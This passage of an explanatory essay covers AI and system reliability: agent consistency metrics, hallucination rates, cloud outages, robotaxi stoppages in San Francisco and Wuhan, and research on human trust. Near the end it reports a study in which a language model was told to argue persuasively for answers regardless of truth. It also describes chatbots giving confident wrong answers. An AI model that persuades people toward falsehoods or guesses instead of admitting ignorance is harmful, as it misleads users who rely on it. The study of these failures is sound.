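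This is hard to do because unusual requests are sparse in the records, privacy rules limit what a company can learn about each customer, and the mix of requests changes over time. Zhao offers a research programme rather than a finished method, and suggests using a range when the exact frequencies are unknown. If the railway company knows only that unusual requests make up between 0.5 and 10 percent of the total, it can still say that between 0.25 and 3.1 percent of requests will fail. That range is more useful than "99.6 percent successful" to a passenger deciding how far to trust the assistant, though it is less impressive.

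### Reworded requests, faulty tools and lucky training runs

The same kind of situation can reach a system in many forms. A calculator gives the same answer whether or not the user types spaces around the plus sign, because programmers can make it ignore them. Language models have no such guarantee. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. This is an extreme result from an old model, and it does not show how often real users would choose the bad format, but it shows that a test with one wording per task can miss a large weakness.

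Faulty tools cause similar trouble for AI agents. These systems, usually built on language models, take actions over several steps using tools such as search engines and databases. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent whose search service is briefly unavailable. A robust agent tries again or looks elsewhere, while a brittle one takes the error message to mean that nothing exists. If the timetable database timed out, the railway assistant might tell a passenger that there are no trains to Leeds.

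Sometimes a system fails even though no part is faulty by itself. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. The search tool and the model might each pass their own tests. Pan and colleagues therefore want engineers to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, tool or document collection changes, because evidence about the old configuration may no longer apply.

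A good test score can also be partly due to luck in training. Training usually involves random choices, such as a model's starting values, so repeating the same procedure gives a somewhat different model. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 training experiments 100 times each, changing only the random seed. For image classifiers, a design's average performance did not predict how much its results varied. For models that forecast time series, such as electricity prices, the two were moderately correlated, but these models also produced nearly three times as many unusually bad results. A developer who trains and tests a model once sees only one of the many results the procedure could produce. This need not harm users if the developer deploys the same model that passed the test, but retraining on new data may produce a model that performs differently.

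Coakley and Gundersen cite an experiment by Pham and colleagues in which differences in training software and hardware changed overall accuracy by at most 2.9 percent, but changed accuracy on a single class of image by up to 52.4 percent. Two models with nearly the same overall accuracy can therefore have very different weaknesses.

### Errors over many steps

Small error rates matter more when a task is long. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its mistakes are independent and any one of them ruins the result, it completes 100 steps correctly with a probability of:

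$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

If a task takes 100 steps and any error makes it fail, a system would need to get about 99.9 percent of steps right to finish nine tasks out of ten. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish 99 from 99.9 percent unless it included several hundred steps.

The 37 percent depends on both assumptions. Mistakes may cluster. If the agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks in ten but gets a tenth of the steps wrong on the other, it still averages 99 percent per step but completes 90 percent of tasks. Mistakes may also be recoverable. An agent that notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors has an effective rate of 99.9 percent per step, and so also completes about 90 percent of tasks. Because the per-step figure alone does not determine how an agent will do on long tasks, someone has to test it on them.

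Adding agents to check the work helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Suppose three agents vote on an answer and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, but if all three make the same errors, it is still wrong 10 percent of the time. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which copies of the same model strongly tended to fail together. They also report that in some hierarchies, where agents delegate work to other agents, permission violations rose with the number of layers even when the group completed more tasks. A test that counted only completed tasks would score the extra layers as an improvement.

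### Measures beyond accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tried to measure what a single accuracy figure leaves out. They took their categories from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and tested agents on four things:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether its success rate holds when the wording changes, tools fail or data arrive in another format.
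- Predictability is whether its confidence in its own work matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how bad the consequences are.

For the consistency of outcomes, they run each of $T$ tasks several times, give each task the score mentioned earlier, $(2p-1)^2$ for a success rate $p$, and average the scores:

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{(2p_1-1)^2+(2p_2-1)^2+\dots+(2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

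Suppose an agent attempts three tasks five times each and succeeds five, four and three times. Its success rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 score 1, 0.36 and 0.04, so its consistency, the average of these scores, is about 0.47, although its accuracy is 80 percent. With five runs per task, even an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average.

Two systems with the same accuracy can differ in how consistently they handle the same task. One railway assistant might always succeed with six kinds of ticket out of ten and always fail with the other four, for a consistency of 1. Another might succeed in three attempts out of five with every kind, for a consistency of 0.04. Both are 60 percent accurate. The company could have its staff handle the four kinds of ticket that the first assistant always gets wrong, but if it used the second, it would not know which passengers needed help.

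Prompt robustness is the capped ratio described earlier, $R_{\text{prompt}}=\min(\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}/\text{Acc}_0,\,1)$, where $\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}$ is accuracy on paraphrases and $\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy on the original wording. An agent that solves 120 of 165 tasks as first worded and 102 when they are paraphrased scores 102/120, or 0.85.

The main measure of predictability is 1 minus the average squared gap between the agent's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Two agents that each succeed in 70 tasks out of 100 can therefore score differently. One that reports 70 percent confidence every time scores 0.79. Its confidence is right on average but doesn't show which tasks it is likely to fail. Another that reports 95 percent when it succeeds and 30 percent when it fails scores 0.97. Rabanser and colleagues measure safety as 1 minus the product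 of the probability of a violation and its average severity. They keep this out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1 percent would score 0.99.

### What the agents did

The final version of the study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, while τ-bench simulates airline customer service. They used 165 of the GAIA questions, but only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times and had a language model write five paraphrases of each. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, changed data formats, and asked the agents to rate their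 confidence afterwards.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with a moderate gain on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many still had trouble when only the wording changed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their average success rate better. But on GAIA they were no better than older ones at predicting which tasks they would fail.

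Princeton's *Benchmark*, an online table of the GAIA results, shows how loosely these measures follow accuracy. Four of its 15 agents are:

| Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 73.3% | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The top agent leads the next by six percentage points in accuracy. Multiplying accuracy by prompt robustness gives a rough success rate on reworded tasks, which is about 70 percent for both agents.

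In the lower rows, an agent that fails three quarters of its tasks gets almost the same reliability score as the best ones, though few people would call it reliable. This is partly because an agent that fails at nearly everything is bound to be consistent. An agent with accuracy $a$ cannot score below $(2a-1)^2$ on consistency, which is 0.55 for the agent with 12.9 percent accuracy and only 0.34 for the one with 79.2 percent. The reliability scores are best read alongside accuracy.

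Rabanser and colleagues answer two other objections. The first is that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They reply that this holds only near perfect accuracy, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The second is that consistency is not always good, since a brainstorming tool should vary its ideas. They reply that users can weight the measures to suit the purpose. Both replies seem fair. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, one software setup for each, and a language model to judge safety.

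The finding that reliability gained little also needs some care because two of the three parts of the robustness score were already close to 1 for most agents, so they had little room to rise. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to tools and formats covered only some of what agents meet in practice, and harder changes might have shown more progress or more weakness.

The 15 models do not include the strongest ones of autumn 2026. However, some newer rankings reward consistency. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, includes a data-analysis test of 80 tasks in which an agent gets credit for a task only if all five attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds in 90 percent of attempts would score about 59 percent.

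Better models may also fix some kinds of failure but not others. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that new versions mostly improve on tasks that the older model sometimes completed. When the older model had failed a task on every run, the new one still failed it 93 to 99 percent of the time. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, so it stands to gain if developers believe they need more than a new model. If the finding is right, an upgrade can make the railway assistant more accurate and consistent without helping it handle the unusual requests that cause most of its failures.

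### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A weak spot does less damage if the system detects it. Rabanser and colleagues describe an Air Canada customer who asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. Contrary to the airline's policy, it told him that he could claim a refund after the journey, and it gave no sign that this might be wrong. He bought a full-price ticket to a funeral, the airline refused the refund, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages.

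Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from October 2026, measures how often models guess in this way. Its factual questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including those where the model declined to answer. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other ten wrong has a rate of 100 percent. One that answers 50 correctly, gets ten wrong and declines 40 has a rate of 20 percent, though both gave ten wrong answers.

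Among the models tested by about the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent. The firm also publishes a net score, which counts wrong answers against correct ones but does not penalize declining to answer. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 at its maximum effort setting.

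These figures suggest that, out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 correctly and about 22 wrongly, a hallucination rate of nearly 70 percent, while Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59 correctly and only about five wrongly. Claude answered somewhat more questions correctly, but about one in four of its answers was wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Gemini's, leaving partial answers aside.

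Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good; otherwise Claude is. A lawyer who checks every reference might reasonably choose Claude, while a passenger who can't check the refund rules would do better with Gemini.

Developers can change this behaviour without making a model less knowledgeable. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra also matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's general index of ability. Astra's hallucination rate is not strictly comparable with the later ones, because the October version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy. None of the rates predicts how often a model will be wrong in everyday use, where questions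 are usually easier and a model may be able to look up the answer.

If the railway assistant could detect nine in ten of the unusual requests it would otherwise get wrong and pass them to staff, its failure rate in a stormy week would fall from 3.1 to 0.39 percent, about the same as in a normal week. But staff would then receive 2,700 of every 100,000 requests, in the week when they have the least time to answer them.

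## How delays and shared faults stop real-time systems

Handing difficult cases to staff works only if the staff answer in time. Engineers distinguish hard, firm and soft deadlines by how much a late answer matters. A system must never miss a *hard* deadline, since a single miss can be a disaster. A car's braking command has a hard deadline because, at 70 miles per hour, every tenth of a second of delay adds about three metres to the car's stopping distance. A result that misses a *firm* deadline is worthless, but a few misses do little harm. A video call at 30 frames a second needs a new frame every 33 milliseconds, and the software drops any frame that arrives too late. A result that misses a *soft* deadline loses value gradually. A web page that takes four seconds to load instead of one is annoying but still readable.

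How quickly a driverless taxi needs advice from a remote worker depends on where it is. A slow reply wastes somebody's time at an empty junction, but it may be useless on a freeway. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), the journalist Andrew Hawkins points out that a car at 70 miles per hour has only fractions of a second to respond. If the remote worker needs ten seconds to look at the scene and reply, the car will have travelled about 300 metres. A car on a freeway must therefore be able to respond sensibly by itself.

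### The slowest responses

*The Tail at Scale* (2013), by Jeffrey Dean and Luiz André Barroso of Google, shows how a few unusually slow responses, the "tail" of the title, can delay a whole system. In its example, a web page needs data from 100 servers, each of which usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes a full second one time in a hundred. The average response takes about 20 milliseconds, but the page cannot appear until the last server answers. If the delays are independent, all 100 servers answer quickly only about 37 percent of the time, so about 63 percent of pages take a second to load. To bring slow pages down to 1 percent, each server could be slow only about one time in 10,000.

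The company could also keep the same servers and store the data twice. If the first server does not answer promptly, the page sends the request to a second one. When the two are slow independently of each other, both are slow one time in 10,000, which is the rate the company needs. Dean and Barroso report a test in which sending a request to a second server after 10 milliseconds cut the time within which 99.9 percent of requests finished from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds, and added only 2 percent more requests. This does not help if both servers are slow for the same reason, such as an overloaded network, because the extra requests make the overload worse.

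### Availability, in chains and in copies

A service's availability is the share of time for which it works. With $T_f$ as the average running time between failures and $T_r$ as the average time to repair one:

$$A=\frac{T_f}{T_f+T_r}$$

An availability figure means little without the deadline by which the system must respond. A service with 99.9 percent availability is down for nearly nine hours a year, which could be a single outage or 3.6 seconds in every hour. A shop's card terminal could handle the short gaps by trying again, but a nine-hour outage could lose the shop a whole day's trading. In a car, losing the brakes for 3.6 seconds every hour would be deadly, while being unable to start the car for nine hours once a year would be a nuisance.

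Services that depend on one another multiply their downtime. A card payment may need the shop's internet connection, its bank, the card network, a fraud check, the customer's bank and several other services. If there are ten, each up 99.9 percent of the time, and their failures are independent, the payment can go through with a probability of:

$$0.999^{10}\approx 0.990$$

For about 87 hours a year, at least one link in the chain is down, although each company can truthfully report fewer than nine hours of downtime.

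The chain's downtime depends on whether its services fail independently. If all ten lost power together and at no other time, the chain would be down for fewer than nine hours, the same as any one of them. Shared faults therefore reduce a chain's total downtime, but they make it more likely that a service and its backup are down together. If two copies of a service fail independently, and either can do the job, both are down one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. If one failure in ten hits both copies, they are down together for about 53 minutes a year, a hundred times longer.

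### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's cloud service in northern Virginia stopped or slowed many online services, including Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and Lloyds Bank in Britain. Amazon's public account, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025), traces the outage to a delay. DynamoDB is a database that many other services use, and they find it through an entry in the internet's address system. One Amazon program drew up lists of addresses, and three independent copies of a second program published them, so that publishing could continue if one copy failed.

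One of the copies became unusually slow. It checked that its list was newer than the published one, but by the time it published the list, a newer one was already in place, and the old list replaced it. Another copy, which was deleting lists that were many versions old, then deleted this one too. This left the entry empty, so programs that looked up the database found no address. The system had three copies to guard against breakdown, but this fault could only happen because there was more than one.

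Engineers restored the entry in less than three hours. By then the fault had spread to the system that rents out Amazon's servers, which uses the database to keep track of its physical machines and had lost track of many of them. When the database came back, the system tried to recover so many machines at once that attempts expired before finishing and went back into the queue, so it was busy but made no progress. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had to hold back new work and restart some of the system's machines. Customers could not start new servers normally until 1:50 the next afternoon, 14 hours after the trouble began, which is more downtime than a 99.9 percent availability target allows in a year and a half.

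### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation of the utility PG&E cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo told the state regulator in a filing that the first traffic lights went dark at about noon and that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point before 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began calling some of them back, but only because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Remote staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood at dark junctions until they got a reply. Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of them the next day.

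Remote help that works well all afternoon can collapse within minutes. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, each of whom needs 30 seconds per request. Together the workers can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once every 40 minutes, or 20 requests a minute in total, so almost every car gets an answer straight away.

In a blackout, each car might need help again ten minutes after its last answer. At first that makes 80 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 40 cars a minute. The growth slows because a waiting car sends no new requests, and it ends when the cars still moving send exactly as many as the staff can answer. With a waiting time of $W$ minutes, this happens when:

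$$\frac{800}{10+W}=40,\quad\text{so } W=10$$

Each car now drives for ten minutes and then waits for ten. At any moment 400 cars, half the fleet, are stopped in the road, though no car is broken and nobody on the remote team has made a mistake.

Before that point, requests could rise by half, from 20 to 30 a minute, and passengers would barely notice. This fits Waymo's account of five fairly quiet hours followed by a sudden backlog, although the filing doesn't explain what changed at about 5 p.m. Darkness, evening traffic and the spread of the outage might all have contributed. In the example, doubling the staff or halving the number of questions would remove most of the queue. Waymo has worked on reducing the questions, and cars with information about a regional outage now request confirmation less often. It also alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

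Waymo has been less open about its remote staff. At a hearing in March 2026, the company said it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A Waymo manager told the city's supervisors that the company adjusts remote help to demand, but his colleague could not tell them how many people it had added for emergencies.

### How many cars, and for how long

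Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not continue without outside help. Only 829 cars were in the area, so each stopped about twice on average. KQED and the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, both misreported the count as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic signals, because the count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic jams.

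In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, so someone had to fetch it in at most about 64. A two-minute stop and a two-hour stop count the same in that percentage, and at the hearing Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic. As with the slow servers, a few very long delays can cause most of the disruption.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with six on the Saturday before. In seven of them, immobilised Waymo cars blocked public transport, making one vehicle 41 minutes late. Firefighters heading to the substation fire that caused the blackout had to move a Waymo car so that other crews could get through. An ambulance that set off at 5:14 p.m.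 met a disabled car and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:43 p.m. a dispatcher rang Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew near Grant Avenue and was still on hold ten minutes later.

That evening Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo attributed the slow answers to the surge in requests from its cars, according to SFCTA, so the people who could have had the cars moved were hardest to reach when the cars most needed moving. Daniel Lurie, the mayor, texted Waymo's chief executive. His first message, about the fire engine, went out at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Since July 2026 a California law has required hotlines like this one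 to connect callers to a human within 30 seconds.

Suspending rides did not clear the streets. Most of the reports reached the city between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, when Waymo still had to move its cars to the kerb and return them to its depots in waves.

The figures from both sides have weaknesses. SFMTA believes that its records leave out many incidents because the city's staff were busy with the emergency, and admits that it often can't separate the effects of stalled cars from those of the blackout. Calls to the emergency number rose by about 40 percent that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had to move, while the city documented at least four such incidents. The regional railway and the city's light rail also cut their services, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*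 (2025), but a train waiting in a tunnel does not block an ambulance.

Waymo wrote afterwards that it had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. This explanation is believable, because a sensible precaution that causes no trouble when a few dozen cars follow it can block a city when hundreds do. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure", though either kind of failure can delay an ambulance.

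Waymo also described the evening as a "novel challenge" for its fleet. That is only partly true, because on 8 June 2025, when the city had also activated its emergency centre, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. The company acted only after a text from the mayor. *Fast Company* later obtained data from the city's traffic management centre, and Futurism's *Beta Tested* (2026) uses them to argue that driverless cars are a continuing drain on public staff. Futurism is openly hostile to the industry, but the June calls are consistent with its argument.

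### Wuhan, and the danger of a stopped car

On the evening of 31 March 2026, dozens of driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), which puts the company's fleet in the city at more than 1,000 cars. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. That many cars would almost never break down independently at the same moment, so they must have shared a cause.

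The cause is less certain. The police suspected a "system failure", and a customer-service worker told one passenger that the network was down. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered their "minimum risk strategy" of stopping where they were. It gives no source, but the explanation fits the other reports. By early September Baidu had restarted the service in some outlying districts but had not published the specific cause or its remedy, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

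FintecDaily also quotes an industry insider who defended such stops as an active safety measure. Stopping is the safe response for many machines. A factory robot that freezes when a sensor fails usually harms nobody. But a drone that shuts down in flight falls, and a two-legged robot that loses power may topple onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. A car can stop safely in a car park, but not on an expressway. A driver who follows at 80 kilometres per hour, needs 1.5 seconds to react and brakes firmly will travel about 75 metres before stopping. At night or round a bend, that may be further than the driver can see.

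City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that a passenger named Lu was stuck in a robotaxi on the Third Ring Road for nearly two hours while lorries sped past on both sides, and could not get through on the car's emergency system. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into the traffic. Videos showed other vehicles running into the backs of stopped cars, according to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, though the police knew of no injuries.

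### When to carry on

Whether a car in doubt should stop or carry on depends on what each would cost. If $p$ is the chance that carrying on causes a crash, $C$ the cost of the crash and $S$ the cost of stopping, then it should carry on when:

$$p\,C<S$$

Suppose a car at a dark junction has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 million crash if it carries on. The expected cost of carrying on is then $10. If the car stops to ask a remote worker for help, it holds up 20 drivers whose time is worth $18 an hour each, or $6 a minute in total. Waiting is cheaper than carrying on if the reply comes within 100 seconds. A 30-second wait costs $3, while a ten-minute wait costs $60.

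The figures are invented, and a car that is unsure what it sees may also be unsure of $p$. But the example shows that the car needs to know the length of the queue, which none of its sensors can measure. A rule that tells every car to stop and ask depends on a quick answer, so it is right for one car in doubt but wrong for 400. The disruption from stopping also grows faster than the number of cars, because they get in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so they might have to be freed in a particular order. It adds that this may be difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

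Graceful degradation is a middle course between stopping dead and driving on as normal, such as pulling over at the next safe place. China may soon demand something similar. According to 凤凰网, the final draft of a national standard, completed in June 2026, requires a car to cope using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

A fallback works only if it doesn't depend on whatever has failed. A car that needs the cloud to find a safe place to park has no fallback in an outage. The same requirement applies to the remote staff who support the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to make sure that companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to the Reuters report *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026). In an earthquake,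 a second team would add little if it reached the cars through the same damaged mobile network.

Fixing the fault that caused one stoppage may not prevent the next. On 4 July 2026, months after Waymo had changed how its cars handle blackouts, a traffic jam following a fireworks display stranded dozens of them in San Francisco's Presidio park, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some of the cars ran out of power while stuck, and tow trucks had to remove them.

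## How people judge whether a system works

People judge most machines by the small part of a machine's behaviour that they see, plus whatever they believe about how it works and who made it. A driver stuck behind a stalled robotaxi, for example, cannot tell whether it stopped because of a queue of requests, a flat battery or an overcautious rule.

### What it does, how it works, what it is for

Much of the theory began with trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman held that we look for three things in another person: *ability* (skill in the matter at hand), *integrity* (keeping to principles we find acceptable) and *benevolence* (having motives that fit ours). According to the summary of their model in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a shortfall in any of the three can weaken trust. Some people are also more inclined to trust than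 others, and whether someone acts on their trust depends on how risky the situation looks.

Since a machine arguably has no intentions and so no benevolence, as *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) notes, Lee and See replaced the three qualities with three kinds of information about a machine:

- Performance is what the machine does, including its past record. It corresponds to ability, and Lee and See compare it to what the engineer Thomas Sheridan called robustness.
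- Process is how the machine works, and whether its methods suit the situation. It corresponds to integrity.
- Purpose is why the designers built the machine, and whether people are using it as intended. It corresponds to benevolence.

Suppose a hospital buys a robot that carries medicines to the wards. A nurse may trust it because it has arrived on time all month, because she knows it follows a stored map and stops for obstacles, or because she knows the maker designed it for hospital corridors. Some of these reasons apply better than others in new conditions. A month of punctual deliveries is weak evidence of what will happen when the wireless network fails. But a nurse who knows the robot needs the network to open fire doors can work out that it will get stuck, even if she has never seen this happen.

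People also infer one kind of information from another, for instance by guessing a machine's methods from its results, and these guesses can be wrong. The broker's insurance assistant described earlier performs perfectly in every way a customer is likely to notice, and only knowing its purpose would put the customer on guard. Lee and See cite research suggesting that trust with a single basis is more volatile than trust with several, and that trust in someone's motives is less fragile than trust in their record alone.

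People's prior experience and disposition also affect how they judge a system. In a study that Lee and See cite, pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. But a trusting disposition need not make people careless. In another study, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53 percent of its failures, while low scorers detected only 19 percent. Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

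### Trust plotted against performance

A person's trust in a machine is calibrated when it matches the machine's capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis, calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and undertrust below it.

A person's trust can match a system's average reliability and still be wrong in particular situations. Suppose the hospital robot arrives on time for 95 percent of trips through quiet corridors but for only 60 percent during visiting hours, and that 85 percent of trips are quiet. Overall, about 90 percent of its trips are on time. A nurse who always expects 90 percent is right on average, but she overtrusts the robot by 30 percentage points during visiting hours. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks *specificity*, because it does not vary with the situation. If she lowered her expectation during visiting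 hours, but only to 85 percent, her trust would have poor *resolution*, meaning that a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

The graph also shows why robustness matters for calibration. When conditions change, a fragile system becomes less capable, so its point moves left at once. The point stays at the same height until the person notices, which leaves it above the line. A robust system's point barely moves, and the person's existing trust is still about right. People therefore have less to keep track of with a robust system, even if it performs no better under ordinary conditions.

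### How much performance counts

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) collected 29 studies to find out what trust in robots depends on. Ten of them reported usable correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Trust had an average correlation of 0.34 with the robot's performance, which includes its reliability and failure rate. The average was 0.11 for the environment, 0.09 for characteristics of the person, and 0.03 for the robot's other attributes, such as its personality or likeness to a human.

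In eleven experimental studies that compared groups, a robot's performance made a difference of 0.71 standard deviations in average trust. If trust scores follow a bell curve, about three quarters of people with the better-performing robot trusted it more than the average person with the worse one did. The robot's attributes made a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, and the person's own characteristics made almost none.

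These results support the view that people trust robots that work, but the 0.71 comes from only two studies, as Hancock and colleagues acknowledge. The studies also measured trust almost entirely by asking people about it once, after a single session. A military example illustrates the pattern more clearly than the statistics do. Soldiers in Iraq never used SWORD, an armed robot deployed in 2007, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

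Later reviews confirm that performance affects trust, but find that many other factors do too. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a 2021 update by the same group, kept the division into robot, person and context and added further factors. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, examines the vulnerability of the person doing the trusting, which they think researchers often overlook. For AI in general, Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021) drew on 65 articles in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Reliability predicted trust, but so did factors unrelated to performance, and they remark that designers could use the findings to raise or lower trust as they wish. In *Trust in AI*, a talk on this work, Hancock (2021) called reliability "critical" and the rigorous research "threadbare", and warned that the model could help to increase trust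 even in malevolent systems.

A newer and larger analysis finds a smaller role for performance. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, a doctoral thesis, combined 120 studies from 104 articles. Some of the average correlations with trust in AI, corrected for measurement error, are:

| Factor | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Perceived ability of the AI | 0.70 |
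| Attitude towards technology | 0.65 |
| Social influence | 0.57 |
| Quality of the AI's information | 0.37 |
| Human-like qualities | 0.32 |
| Transparency | 0.26 |
| The AI's performance | 0.24 |

The correlation between a system's performance and people's trust in it varies widely with the setting and the method. Yu estimates that it lies between −0.09 and 0.56 in the middle 80 percent of settings, so in some of them people trust a better system no more than a worse one. The correlation was 0.36 in observational studies and 0.15 in experiments. It was 0.28 when researchers measured trust as an attitude and 0.14 when they measured behaviour. An experimental correlation of 0.15 corresponds to a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, less than half of what the early robot experiments showed. Part of the gap may exist because people can see a robot drop things, while the judgements of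 many AI systems are hard to check.

Understanding how a system works seems to matter about as much as its performance. Yu's figure for transparency is 0.26. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) found a statistically significant but moderate correlation across 90 studies.

Trust in AI is more strongly associated with perceived ability (0.70) than with performance (0.24). People trust an AI system they believe to be good, but its actual quality may only weakly affect that belief. Another possible explanation is that questionnaires often ask about ability and trust in the same sitting, and someone who likes a system will tend to rate it highly on both. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that controls how good the system is and how much people can find out about it.

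### An adviser that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could, whether or not that answer was true. On the first four questions the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often it changed the participant's mind.

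In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser that had been right on all four earlier questions persuaded 95 percent of them, the one that had been right on half persuaded 80 percent, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61 percent. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. The three advisers then persuaded 90, 88 and 89 percent, so their earlier mistakes made little difference.

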